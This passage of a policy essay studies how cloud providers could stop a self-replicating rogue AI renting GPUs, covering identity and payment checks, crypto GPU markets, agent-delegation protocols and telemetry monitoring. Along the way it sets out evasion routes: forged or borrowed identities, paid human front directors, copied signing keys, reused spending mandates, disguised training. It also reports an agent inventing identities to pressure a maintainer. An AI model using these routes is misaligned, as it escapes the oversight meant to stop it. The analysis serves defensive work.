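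Checking every account is the only option that covers those small models, and people object to it mainly because of the cost. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, according to a survey that Egan and Heim cite. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposal would be far cheaper, at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the Department didn't know how many resellers sell cloud services, so it estimated that the proposal would affect anywhere from 25 to 1,837 companies. The average cost per company would be about $11,000 a year at the low end and $93,000 at the high end.

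The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that, under a rule that verifies only foreign customers, identifying a customer, verifying the details and filing the records would take an employee 20 minutes on average. At that rate, a provider with a million new customers a year would need about 170 full-time employees for the work. Software could do most of the checks much faster, but an AI could attempt automated checks repeatedly with nobody watching.

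As a compromise, Egan and Heim suggest light checks for all customers and thorough ones for the largest. The same approach could work with a much lower threshold for thorough checks. A provider might check a phone number and payment details before renting out an ordinary server, verify the customer's identity before renting out one GPU, and check the company and its owners before renting out eight. Most customers never need a GPU, so they would hardly notice the stricter checks.

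The privacy objection is harder to answer, because the harm falls partly on people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a dissident who runs a website from a foreign server. Stored identity documents can also leak, which would harm customers and give a rogue AI genuine identities to use. The Commerce proposal would restrict the records to employees who need them and let providers keep a description of a document instead of a copy. Providers would do well to keep descriptions, since they are of little use to a thief.

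Small sellers would find these requirements harder to meet than Amazon or Microsoft would. The Department considered exempting them but decided against it because malicious customers could use the exempt companies. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to an AI, which can compare hundreds of providers without tiring. To reduce the burden, the proposal would let resellers adopt the identification program of the company whose services they resell.

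The proposal would also let a provider of any size apply for an exemption from identity checks if it ran a good program for detecting abuse. The provider would have to define warning signs, watch for them and respond, for example by suspending the account. This might be a poor substitute for identity checks on human criminals, since nobody could trace the customer afterwards. But a rogue AI has no customer to trace, and finding and closing its accounts directly raises the removal rate. A provider that does this well could contribute more than one that checks identities but doesn't monitor accounts afterwards.

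KYC rules also need to be enforced. American regulators didn't enforce bank reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply. Cloud regulators would start with less expertise than the companies they regulate. A rogue AI would benefit from every provider that ignored its own KYC policy.

### Whether AI agents can pass

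Some companies that commented on the Commerce Department's plans thought even human hackers were savvy enough to avoid identity checks. There is some direct evidence about AI agents from RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025 by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. RepliBench breaks self-replication into skills such as obtaining resources, copying weights out of a protected server, setting up working copies on other machines and keeping them running. Testing these separately shows which steps a model can already do, without letting it do all of them in sequence.

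In one group of tasks, the model must fool a simple know-your-customer (KYC) system with a photograph of a nonexistent person and a matching identity document. The Institute included these tasks because it considers this skill crucial for a rogue agent to get access to ordinary financial services. Other tasks test whether an agent can deploy a copy of itself that can then deploy further copies.

The five models that the Institute tested for its 2025 paper could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled with the identity check. This result is probably out of date. In December 2025, the Institute reported that success rates across its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. That figure combines many skills, so it doesn't show how much models improved at passing identity checks, but nothing suggests that this skill was an exception.

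Even a perfect score on RepliBench's identity task might not mean that an agent could pass a real provider's check. The test system was deliberately simple, and a commercial check may require live video, compare the document with an official database, or detect that the same face has applied under several names. But many cloud accounts don't require an identity document, so an agent that fails the task might never encounter a real check.

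Agents have also used false identities outside identity checks. In runs by the Institute in July 2026, an agent invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer, a person who looks after a program that others use. This is evidence that an agent may invent people when doing so helps with its task. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agent could get past a provider's check, because a maintainer usually can't verify the identity of strangers who send messages.

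Forged documents get past some commercial identity checks. In 2024, reporters at the news site 404 Media passed the identity verification of OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, using an image of a fake document that cost $15. This one case doesn't show how often forgeries succeed, and reliable rates are hard to find because a company usually learns about the forgeries it missed only if the customer later causes trouble.

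Borrowed identities are harder to catch than forged ones because the documents are genuine. A person might rent out their identity for money, or help the AI because they sympathize with it. A stolen account, like the one at Modal Labs, bypasses the check. Shell companies can also hide who is behind an account, so both American proposals require identifying beneficial owners. But a helper who agrees to be named as the owner satisfies that requirement too, at least until investigators visit.

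Identity checks have to be stricter when each approved customer can rent more machines. In the earlier example, with one application a day, 30 days of survival and a check that stops 99 of 100 applications, each copy leaves an average of 0.3 successors. If a new account can rent 20 machines instead of one and the AI can pay for them, the average rises to six, and the same check fails to prevent growth. The check would then have to stop more than 99.8% of applications, compared with about 97% if every new account is limited to one machine. Providers can impose such a limit without checking identity documents, and raise it for customers who have paid their bills for a few months.

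## Payment checks and machines rented with cryptocurrency

Many cloud providers never ask for an identity document, so a customer's payment is often their best evidence of who the customer is. Akamai, a large hosting company, asks new customers for a valid payment method "to confirm your identity". A bank has usually checked the holder's identity, and the provider relies on that check instead of making its own. But payment checks exist mainly to make sure the provider gets paid, and a rogue AI that paid on time would look like a good customer.

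### What each kind of payment reveals

When a customer pays by card, the provider asks the bank that issued the card to approve the charge. The bank knows who the cardholder is, while the provider typically learns a name and a billing address. Some banks also ask the cardholder to confirm the purchase, for example in an app, which stops a thief who has only the card number. The provider cannot tell from these checks whether a person or a program is buying, although some newer payment protocols record an agent's authority to spend.

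Fraud-scoring software estimates how likely a purchase is to be fraudulent, using details such as the customer's location and the age of the email address. The provider can refuse a customer with a bad score or ask for more proof. Mastercard sells a service that uses machine learning to find patterns in data from many businesses. Because the data is pooled, a suspicious signup by a self-replicating AI at one provider can hurt the next copy's chances at another.

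If the card is stolen, its owner may notice the charge and dispute it. The bank then takes the money back from the provider in a chargeback. PerLod, a hosting company, warns customers that a chargeback may lead it to suspend the service immediately. This can be slow, since an owner who only reads monthly statements could take weeks to notice the charge.

A bank transfer reveals more about the sender, because the bank has identified the account's owner and the recipient usually sees the sender's name. An AI would need to use an account in the name of a real person or company, or pass the bank's identity check itself.

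Customers can also buy credit in advance and use it up as the machine runs. The seller doesn't have to trust them to pay a bill later, so it has less reason to ask who they are. It can still lose money to a chargeback if a customer bought the credit with a stolen card. How much the seller learns about a customer from a prepaid balance depends on how the customer paid for it.

Stablecoins reveal the least about the customer. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to keep it worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar. The owner holds it in a wallet, which is essentially a cryptographic key that any program can generate without giving a name. No bank can reverse the payment, but the issuer can freeze the coins at a particular address, as the issuers of USDT and USDC, the two largest stablecoins, sometimes do when police ask. A freeze blocks the next payment but doesn't cancel computing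 already bought. A copy that had prepaid $5,000 for an H100 at $84 a day would keep running for about two months unless the provider also acted.

### How billing limits the size of a fraud

A limit on unpaid bills restricts how much computing each fraudulent account can get, though it doesn't prevent the fraud. If a provider lets each new customer run up a $500 bill before collecting any money, an AI with a worthless card could use an H100 for about six days. To keep a $670-a-day server running for a month, it would need about 40 such accounts, and the fraud software could detect it at each signup.

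Providers also limit free trials. Google Cloud ends its trial after three months or once the customer has used $150 of credit, whichever comes first. Akamai excludes GPU machines from its free credit. The Dutch provider Leafcloud began charging a deposit because people were using its trials to mine cryptocurrency, as it explains in *Why charge a deposit on a free cloud trial?* A deposit adds to the cost of setting up each copy of the AI, which slows growth even if the AI eventually gets the money back.

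These limits work best against customers who don't pay. An AI with a steady income could qualify for higher limits over time. The accounts with the highest limits belong to established companies, which makes them valuable to steal.

### GPU markets that take cryptocurrency

GPUFlow, a GPU marketplace that takes only cryptocurrency, doesn't identify its customers. It argues that the duty to check identity comes from the rules of card companies and banks, not from renting out GPUs, so a platform that never handles ordinary money doesn't have that duty. That is roughly right for the United States, but India's rules require providers to record validated names however the customer pays. A marketplace can also choose to check identities. MicroDC's *Terms of Service* (2026) require both hosts and renters to upload government identification and pass a liveness check, which tests whether a real person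 is in front of the camera.

Akash is the best-documented of the open markets. Independent hosts bid to run a customer's software, the customer picks a host, and a blockchain records the lease. The customer can pay from a cryptocurrency wallet, or by card or bank transfer, according to Akash Network's *Billing & Credits*. Javed (2026), in *Q1 2026 Report*, explains that since March 2026 Akash has automatically used each payment to buy and destroy its own token, which creates a dollar-priced credit for the host. This conversion keeps prices stable for both sides and involves no identity check.

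Akash has also offered $10 of free credit to people who provide neither a card nor a wallet. At Spheron's November 2026 price of $2.64 an hour, that would pay for less than four hours on an H100. Akash Network's *Console*, a planning document for its website, acknowledges that other clouds commonly restrict their trials more.

Akash's hosts can refuse customers, but they have few tools for deciding whom to refuse. *Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024) proposed software that would let hosts block programs that violate their policies, partly by using a shared database of known offensive applications. The proposal was still a draft in July 2025. A year later, Akash introduced protected hardware that keeps hosts from seeing a renter's data, according to a notice copied in Simplify's *Akash Network*. Honest customers have good reasons to want this protection, but it makes it harder for hosts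 to tell what they are running.

io.net looks similar from the outside, but a single company runs it. Own Your Mind's *io.net*, a critical review, points out that almost anyone can supply GPUs, while the company controls the matching, the billing and the software that hosts must run. It can deny service to any customer, and the network would stop if its servers did. The company's documentation, *Overview*, likewise describes central systems for login, activity logs and billing. io.net takes both cards and stablecoins. It limits how many payments a new account can make in an hour, and its staff review first deposits of $1,000 or more. A smaller deposit can still pay for more than two weeks on one H100 at its April 2026 price of $2.20 an hour.

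An AI wouldn't have to pay extra to use these markets. Own Your Mind reports that an H100 costs about seven cents an hour less on Akash than on io.net. Amazon raised its price for reserved H100s to $5.19 an hour in July 2026, according to Blockworks Research's *Financializing the AI Supply Chain*.

### How many GPUs these markets have

The number of GPUs a network reports is a poor guide to how many a customer can rent. io.net had 327,000 registered GPUs in early 2026, but only about 6,720 passed its daily verification, according to Own Your Mind. The gap goes back to 2024, when people registered large numbers of fake devices to collect rewards. Around that time, Cryptonary found 817,992 devices that had connected within 30 days, 117,343 that had passed a test, and 19,578 that customers could use.

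The lower figure can be roughly checked against reported usage. io.net reported 7.1 million hours of computing for January 2025, equivalent to about 9,500 devices running all month. A real network of several thousand GPUs is therefore plausible, although nobody has audited the reported hours.

| Network | Date | GPUs available | GPUs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | November 2024 | 645 | 427 |
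| Akash | First quarter of 2026, average | 334 | 84 |
| Akash | 23 June 2026 | 249 | 119 |
| io.net | Early 2026 | About 6,720 verified daily | Not known |
| Gonka | February 2026 | Over 12,000 H100-equivalents | Not known |

The 2024 figures for Akash come from Akash Network's own capacity page. The early 2026 figures come from TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarizes a report by the research firm Messari. The June figures come from *Akash Network AKT* (2026). Akash has elsewhere claimed more than 1,000 GPUs "deployed across the network", which may include machines that have since left. Many of its GPUs are gaming cards, which can't run the largest models.

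Coinlive took the Gonka figure from the network's own statistics page. Gonka pays its members to run AI models for customers, so much of its capacity may not be available to someone who wants a whole machine for their own software.

### Qureshi's claim

Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the cryptocurrency investment firm Dragonfly, claimed around 1 September 2026 that wallets and permissionless GPU markets, where nobody has to approve a user, already supply what a rogue AI needs. He had made a related argument in March, in Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026). He said that crime is the thing an AI agent can do that is hard for a human, because nobody can put the agent in jail.

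Qureshi is right about survival. Akash alone had 130 idle GPUs in June 2026, and a mid-sized model needs only one good GPU. An agent can also handle the rental itself. Javed describes AkashGuard, an agent that took third place in its category at a hackathon in February 2026. It checks a set of running services every 30 seconds. If its confidence that one has failed is high enough, it closes the lease, accepts another host's bid and waits until the replacement is running. A person set up and funded the account, but nobody has to be involved after that. The same program could presumably replace a copy of an AI that a host had shut down.

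The claim is weaker for growth, because these markets are small. A server with eight H200s, enough for one copy of GLM-5.2, costs about $1,060 a day at Spheron's on-demand price. All of Akash's customers together spent $253,250 on leases in the first quarter of 2026, or about $2,800 a day, which is less than three such servers would have cost. Those servers would also have stood out, because Akash signed 43,540 new leases that quarter and earned an average of about $6 on each.

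Small models would be less conspicuous, and more copies would fit on the available GPUs. If each of io.net's 6,720 GPUs could run one copy of a small model, the population could grow into the thousands before running out of GPUs, assuming it outbid existing customers and io.net didn't intervene. Capacity could also grow, because higher prices would attract more hosts and Akash is already recruiting owners of gaming cards.

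Parity is out of reach on these numbers. The three networks together have about 19,000 GPUs, counting every Akash and io.net card as an H100. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 460,904 H100s and closely related chips in the large clusters it tracks, excluding Nvidia's newer generations. On this generous count, the crypto markets' share would be about 4%.

Qureshi's point about jail also doesn't account for financial controls. Cryptocurrency exchanges in the US and Europe have to identify their customers, and a stablecoin's issuer can freeze it. An AI that earned and spent only cryptocurrency might never need an exchange, but its hosts would, because they pay for electricity in ordinary money. An exchange that traced a host's coins to a theft could block them, which would give the host a reason to care who its customers are.

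Most blockchains are also public, so investigators who identify a wallet that paid for 50 machines can find all 50 rentals. But someone has to identify the wallet first. If an AI stole the money, the victim will look for the wallet, but if it earned the money through honest work and paid its bills, investigators might never look.

### Spore.fun

The closest thing to a real test is Spore.fun, an experiment that began in December 2024. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for four months and interviewed two of its developers. The agents ran in trusted execution environments, parts of a chip that keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. Each agent therefore held the keys to its own wallet. The owner of such a machine can still switch it off.

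A new agent launched a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency with no purpose beyond speculation, and promoted it on the social network X. The agent was supposed to pay for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If it missed the target within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent had to shut itself down.

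The agents carried out this cycle without anyone approving each step. They created coins, set up their own X logins, posted constantly and launched offspring when they reached the threshold. The original agent wrote more than 17,000 posts over the four months, nearly all of them replies.

But people supplied much of what a rogue AI would have to find for itself. The developers wrote the rules for reproduction, and the blockchain company Phala provided the machines. Every agent used the same language model, so the offspring inherited settings and a wallet instead of copying model weights to a new provider. The developers kept a kill switch. X could suspend the accounts at any time and required a verified phone number for accounts using its developer tools.

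The developers also had to rescue the agents from trading bots. The bots watched the public wallets that paid for each launch and bought up the new coin within the same block of transactions, which left little for other buyers. Hu and Rong report that this wiped out the first generation. The developers rewrote the launch process twice before it worked reasonably well. The bots' operators only wanted a profit, but a defender could use the same method to quickly spot a new copy whose parent pays from a known wallet.

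The offspring came in generations of two, six, four and one, so the number of successors per agent fell from three to about 0.7 and then to 0.25. By 18 May 2025, all 13 had stopped running and only the original remained. Its wallet held $114,072.

That balance would pay for an H100 at $84 a day for more than three and a half years, so the original probably covered its costs, although Hu and Rong do not report what the agents spent on computing. It is harder to say whether the offspring did. The money came from people betting on a coin during a boom, and much of the appeal was that the agents were new, so the thousandth copy of a rogue AI could hardly count on the same enthusiasm.

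### Whether agents can earn more than they cost

Other evidence on earnings has similar problems. Hu and Rong describe Truth Terminal, an AI persona on X that obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. That would rent an H100 at $84 a day for more than a year and a half, but it was a single payment to an AI that had become a minor celebrity. Neither Truth Terminal nor Spore.fun is strong evidence of what an agent could earn month after month from customers who want work done. The simulated vending-machine business earned well below the cost of a large model's server.

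Mining cryptocurrency doesn't require customers. Spheron, for example, rents out H100s for mining a coin called Pearl. But competition lowers the profit here too, because anyone else can rent the same GPU. An AI might profit for a few weeks after a coin's price jumps, but it couldn't rely on mining to pay for steady growth. The people who abused Leafcloud's trials made money because Leafcloud was paying for the machines.

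A convincing test would give an agent a small starting sum, charge it the market price for computing and record everything it earned over several months. It would exclude gifts and income from speculation on the agent's own coin, and log every time a person helped. It would also run many copies at once, because the first copy to find profitable work may leave little of it for the others. Until somebody publishes such a test, honest work looks like an uncertain way for a rogue AI to pay for more than a few copies. Theft might bring in more money, but it would give the victims a reason to trace the wallet.

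## Who is the customer when an AI agent does the buying

Cloud providers can't keep rogue AI out by refusing to sell to software, because people and companies now lawfully let software buy things for them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which can compare products in a web browser and order one. A company's agent might rent a GPU overnight for a job, and most providers would want the business. So the provider has to find out which agent is acting, for whom, what that agent may do, and who is responsible for any harm, which is a question a rogue AI can't answer honestly.

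Suppose the small design company from the identity-check example lets an agent spend up to $600 a week to rent one H100, roughly the full weekly price at $84 a day. Most proposals for handling such a customer rely on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key signs a message with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message was signed with that key and hasn't been altered since. A valid signature shows that someone had the key at the time of signing, but not who has it now.

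### Identifiers for agents

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each running agent an ID containing a unique identifier and information about the agent. Each ID would belong to one instance, roughly a single chat session, because instances of the same model can have different users and behave differently. The information might include past incidents and the name of the deployer, the company that runs the agent for its user. The deployer could sign the ID to make it hard to forge. If the agent began spamming websites, each website could block it only from its own service, but could also report its ID to the deployer, which could shut the agent down.

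An agent's ID could also list the agents that created it and the agents it has created. A provider that found one rogue copy could use these links to trace related copies. But the deployer can record a link only if it notices the new copy. Chan and colleagues also did not work out how IDs would function for agents that users run themselves. A self-replicating AI that holds its own weights has no deployer, so it would either have no ID or present somebody else's.

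They recommended limited experiments with IDs, mainly where an agent makes large payments or contacts people. They thought services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps at a reduced rate. A cloud provider could adapt this by renting ordinary servers to any agent but GPUs only to agents with an ID.

An ID doesn't have to name a person, but the 2025 paper describes "identity binding", in which someone verifies a person or company and links them to the agent, much as a license plate links a car to its owner. The provider wouldn't necessarily see the name, because a trusted intermediary could hold it until a court or investigator needed it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes national infrastructure in China built on a similar principle, in which no business learns the identity and only a lawful authority can obtain it. This partly answers the privacy objection to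 identity checks, but the provider then relies entirely on whoever did the verification.

That reliance can be misplaced. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. If a company sold agent credentials as carelessly, rogue AIs would have more reason than honest customers to buy them.

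### Delegated authority

Apps usually get permission to read someone's calendar through a standard called OAuth 2.0. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of agent-identity standards, OAuth assumes that a person consents when access is granted and that authority passes only once, from the person to the app. An agent that works overnight and delegates work to other agents breaks both assumptions. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend to let the agent reuse the person's login token, which makes the agent indistinguishable from the person, or give it a permanent key with broad powers. Newer "on-behalf-of" tokens name the user and the agent separately.

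*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the seller check three linked tokens. In the design company's case, the owner first logs in with an identity provider such as Google, which signs a token confirming the owner's identity. The owner then registers the agent, and a second token describes it. Finally, the owner signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and limits the agent to one H100 and $600 a week. This token has an expiry date and can include an address where the cloud provider can check whether the owner has withdrawn it.

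If an agent passes work to a second agent, the seller needs to check the second agent's authority too. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposal, would require the seller to verify the whole chain of delegation and reject any step that grants more power than the previous agent had. That rule alone doesn't limit total spending, because an agent with a $600 limit could give each of ten offspring a $600 limit unless someone counted all their spending against the same budget.

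Withdrawal also depends on the owner noticing that something is wrong and the seller checking the token again after the rental begins.

### Signed purchase mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Under AP2, the user signs two "mandates", one for what the agent may buy and one for how it may pay. The user approves both on a screen that the language model doesn't control. If the user stays to see the final order, they sign that exact purchase. Otherwise, they sign an "open" mandate that names the agent's public key and sets limits such as a budget, a list of sellers and acceptable items.

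The agent then looks for an offer within those limits. The seller signs the offer, and the agent signs a "closed" mandate for that one purchase and sends it with the open one. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the seller to check the order against the user's limits, and the company that supplies the payment credential to check the payment. Both checks must use ordinary deterministic code, so that an agent can't get a purchase approved by persuading a language model.

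For assurance that the user approved, the seller has to trust either an outside issuer that gave the user a digital credential or the agent's provider, which then signs the mandate with its own key. An AI that had taken over the provider's systems and obtained that key could sign mandates that no customer had approved. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* therefore requires the provider to keep the key out of the agent's reach.

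AP2's designers treat every agent as a potential attacker, because they consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message hijack an agent. This makes their design more relevant to rogue AI than one that relies on the agent behaving as intended. They recommend that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the mandates in their examples last one hour. The payment side may also cancel payment tokens it has already issued.

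By 2026, Google had handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, for further development. The protocol was at version 0.2, and its public sample agents used simulated payment companies.

### Card networks and x402

Card networks are building systems that recognize agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers each agent when it joins and gives it a payment token of its own to use instead of the card number, according to a summary by Legal Context Protocol. The payments company Eco explains that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, unlike AP2, puts a signed statement of the agent's identity into the agent's web requests.

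Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the user approved. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, calls it the evidence layer. He says AP2 defines how companies pass the user's consent to one another, and Verifiable Intent lets a bank or seller prove that consent later. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* gives its status as a draft, version 0.1. When Mastercard launched Verifiable Intent in March 2026, its integration into Agent Pay was still months away, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

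x402 takes the opposite approach and does without an account. A program asks a server for something, and the server replies with a price. The program sends the request again with a signed stablecoin payment attached, a "facilitator" checks the payment, and the server delivers, as BlockEden.xyz (2026) describes. The signature proves that whoever holds the wallet's key agreed to pay. Nobody vouches for that person, or for there being a person at all.

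The industry has embraced x402 faster than customers have. The Linux Foundation (2026) began operating a dedicated x402 foundation on 14 July, with 40 member organizations including Visa, Mastercard and Google. Forkast reported that x402 handled 75.41 million transactions worth $24.24 million over 30 days that summer, or about 32 cents each. The research firm Artemis found that more than 95% of x402 activity was machines testing the system. If the same share applied to the money, genuine purchases that month came to at most about $1.2 million, enough to rent roughly 480 H100s. Most of these purchases were calls to online services rather than GPU rentals. But a GPU seller that required only an x402 payment would know less about its customers than one that also asked for an email address. The seller could also ask for AP2 mandates, which work with x402 payments.

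| Scheme | What the signature covers | Who vouches | How it ends | Adoption in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | The agent's identifier and details | The deployer | The deployer stops the agent, or sellers block the ID | Research proposal |
| Authenticated delegation | The user's grant of authority | An identity provider, for the user; the user, for the agent | Expiry, or withdrawal by the user | Research proposal that extends widely used login standards |
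| AP2 | The user's limits and each purchase | The issuer of the user's credential, or the agent's provider | Expiry, or a canceled payment token | Version 0.2, with FIDO |
| Card-network credentials | The agent's identity; the user's approval | The card network; the user | Presumably the network cancels the agent's token | Agent Pay announced; Verifiable Intent in draft |
| x402 | A single payment | Nobody | Each payment stands alone | Many transactions, mostly tests |

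### Contracts made by software

A seller also needs to know whether a contract with an agent binds anyone. In the United States, it usually does. Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognizes that automated programs can help form contracts, as South and colleagues explain. Under the Act, two programs can make a binding agreement even if no person reviewed it. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The law treats the program as a tool of one of the parties. A rogue AI that rented a server for itself would not be acting for any person or company, so the provider would have nobody to sue.

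If the design company's agent rents two H100s instead of one, the company may still have to pay for both. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent's actions can bind the person it represents if an outsider reasonably believed the agent had permission. Courts developed this doctrine for human agents, and South and colleagues consider its application to AI uncertain. A signed spending limit would help the company, because a provider that had read "$600 a week" could hardly claim it believed the budget was larger.

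Companies are unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer. The Uniform Act also gives sellers a reason to check credentials. If the seller skips a security procedure that both sides agreed to, the buyer may be able to escape the consequences of an error the procedure would have caught.

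### A company with no human members

An AI might try to avoid attribution by acting through a company that nobody owns. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in the mid-2010s that American company law might already permit this. A founder sets up a limited liability company whose operating agreement commits it to follow a program's decisions, then resigns as its only member. The company can still own property and sign contracts, and the program effectively decides which ones.

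Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied that this reading defeats the purpose of the statutes and that courts should reject it. The model law behind many state statutes dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 days in a row. Bayern answers that the operating agreement can change this default rule. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepted that software could control a company and was alarmed by it. He expected states to compete for company registrations instead of closing the gap, and a founder can choose the most permissive state.

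Even if Bayern is right, a cloud provider doesn't have to accept such a company as a customer. The company could show a certificate of registration but couldn't name a living owner or manager. A provider could require one, in line with Chan and colleagues' proposal that every agent in an agent-run company have at least one human who can answer for it. An AI would probably find it easier to pay someone to be that human.

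### Four ways the rental could go

The schemes work best if the design company's agent follows its instructions. The provider sees a valid mandate for one H100, charges the company and knows whom to contact. But AP2's standard limits cover sellers, items and budgets, not what the buyer does with a machine after renting it. An agent could rent the approved H100 and install a copy of itself instead of the company's software without invalidating any of the signatures.

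If the agent exceeds its authority by requesting eight GPUs, the request fails because the seller compares it with the signed limit. The seller would have no mandate to check if the company had just given the agent its card number. It is harder to catch an agent that presents the same $600 mandate to ten providers at once, since each provider sees a valid mandate and the total comes to $6,000. Under AP2, developers are supposed to build agents that cannot sign overlapping purchases, but an AI that controls its own computer could change that software. The payment company is better placed to catch the overlap because all ten requests may pass through its systems. AP2 allows payment companies to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require it.

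If the company's owner dies, or the agent copies itself to a server the owner doesn't know about, the credentials remain valid until they expire, because they prove only that the owner once approved. AP2 binds each open mandate to the agent's key so that a thief can't use the mandate without the key. This protection is weak against an AI that copies itself, because if the key is an ordinary file, the AI can copy it along with the weights, and both copies of the AI can then sign as the agent.

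*Binding Agent ID* (2025) identifies the same weakness, that a key doesn't guarantee who operates an agent or that its code is unchanged. Its proposed system checks the user's biometrics and produces a cryptographic proof of which program ran. The proof could expose altered code but not an exact copy, so detecting a copy would depend on the biometric check. Developers could instead store the key in a chip that never releases it. A copy would then have to request each signature from the original, which would at least link the two.

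A shell company with a paid human director defeats all of these schemes. The company is registered, and the director approves every mandate on time without understanding what the machines do. The director may be legally liable for the harm, but the AI makes the decisions. Because the director's signatures are genuine, checking them can't reveal this.

The need to hire directors limits how fast an AI can grow, though it needs only one to keep running. If one person can front for 20 servers before a provider becomes suspicious, a thousand servers require 50 people, any of whom could go to the police or demand more money.

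### Checking that someone is still in control

Short expiry dates deal with owners who have died or lost interest, but only if a person has to approve each renewal. Suppose providers shut down any GPU rental that a human hasn't confirmed within the past week. A rogue copy that can't fake the confirmation lasts at most seven days. If it sets up a new copy every ten days, as in the earlier example, it leaves at most 0.7 successors on average, and the population shrinks. If it has a 50% chance of faking each confirmation, it lasts 14 days on average and leaves 1.4 successors. Under these assumptions, providers would have to stop more than 70% of fake confirmations for the population to shrink.

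Sellers could build this on existing designs. Under AP2, a seller that can't verify an order against the user's limits can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase in person. But South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users grant permission without a proper review. One weekly request listing all of a company's machines would probably get more attention than a separate request for each machine, and an owner could spot a server they didn't recognize.

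A confirmation still shows only that somebody pressed a button. Providers could occasionally ask the named person to pause a machine and explain over the phone what it was doing. Honest customers might resent this check, so it makes more sense for an eight-GPU server than for a single chip. A coached director could pass, but coaching 50 directors is harder than sending 50 approval requests.

Providers could also ask for deposits. In the earlier budget example, a $1,000 deposit would raise the time a copy needs to save for a successor from about 38 days to 100. If the provider kept the deposit whenever nobody answered a complaint, the money would also cover some of the damage. But deposits do little against an AI with plenty of stolen money, and they hurt honest startups that are short of cash.

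Lawmakers could also make a provider pay for harm done by a machine it rents out when it can't identify a person responsible for that machine. A provider that had recently confirmed who was in charge could pass the claim on to that person, so providers would have a financial reason to ask. But an $84-a-day customer could cause damage worth many times its rent, so some providers would turn away small customers and their agents.

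## What data-center monitoring can detect

Identity, payment and authority checks depend on what a customer presents when a rental begins. Once the machine is running, the provider can also watch what it does. Monitoring could expose AI copies that got past those checks, including copies on stolen accounts. But a provider mostly measures the computation, and a rogue AI's computation can look the same as an honest company's.

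### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud companies know about their customers' work, drawing partly on interviews with six providers. The table adapts the paper's list to a rogue AI and adds complaints from outsiders.

| Signal | Does the provider have it? | What it could reveal about a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Name, card, IP addresses | Yes, though customers can falsify much of it | Several accounts with the same details |
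| Billing records: which chips, for how long | Yes, and customers can hardly falsify them | How large a model the account could run |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Which servers work together, and roughly how hard |
| Chip and memory use inside each server | Some providers do | Whether the work resembles training or inference |
| Traffic to and from the internet | The volume, for billing; the destinations, if it logs them | Contact with victims, other providers or mining networks |
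| Complaints | Only after somebody complains | Spam or break-ins from a particular machine |
| Code, weights, prompts and outputs | No | Which model is running, and on what instructions |

Providers give up some monitoring to respect their customers' privacy. Cloud companies generally promise not to look at customer data without permission, unless they need to do so to keep their systems working or the law compels them. Heim and colleagues therefore judged in 2024 that a provider could easily close an account but could not yet cut off a particular model, such as one that behaved like a computer worm.

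A rogue AI that sends requests to a commercial model, instead of holding its own weights, leaves traces at the company that runs the model. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on using open sources to detect loss of control, suggests looking there for unusual costs and request patterns. It considers infrastructure traces the most promising evidence if the investigator has access to the data.

### Telling training from inference

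Most research on classifying customers' work has focused on detecting whether a chip is training a model, because governments wanted to find large training runs. In both training and inference, the chip runs the model forward on some text. In training, it then works backward to calculate how each weight should change, and updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference.

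An order for tens of thousands of linked chips is a strong clue that a company is training one of the most powerful models. Such training also keeps the chips evenly busy and exchanges little data with the internet. For smaller jobs, the provider has to look at the chips' behavior.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether training can be detected from a GPU's built-in readings, such as power use, temperature, clock speed and memory use. A program can collect these once a second without slowing the work. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other jobs on nine GPU models. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly labeled about 3% of other work as training. It did much worse against disguises that exploited its inner workings, detecting between 43% and 87% of the training when this kind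 of disguise was new to it.

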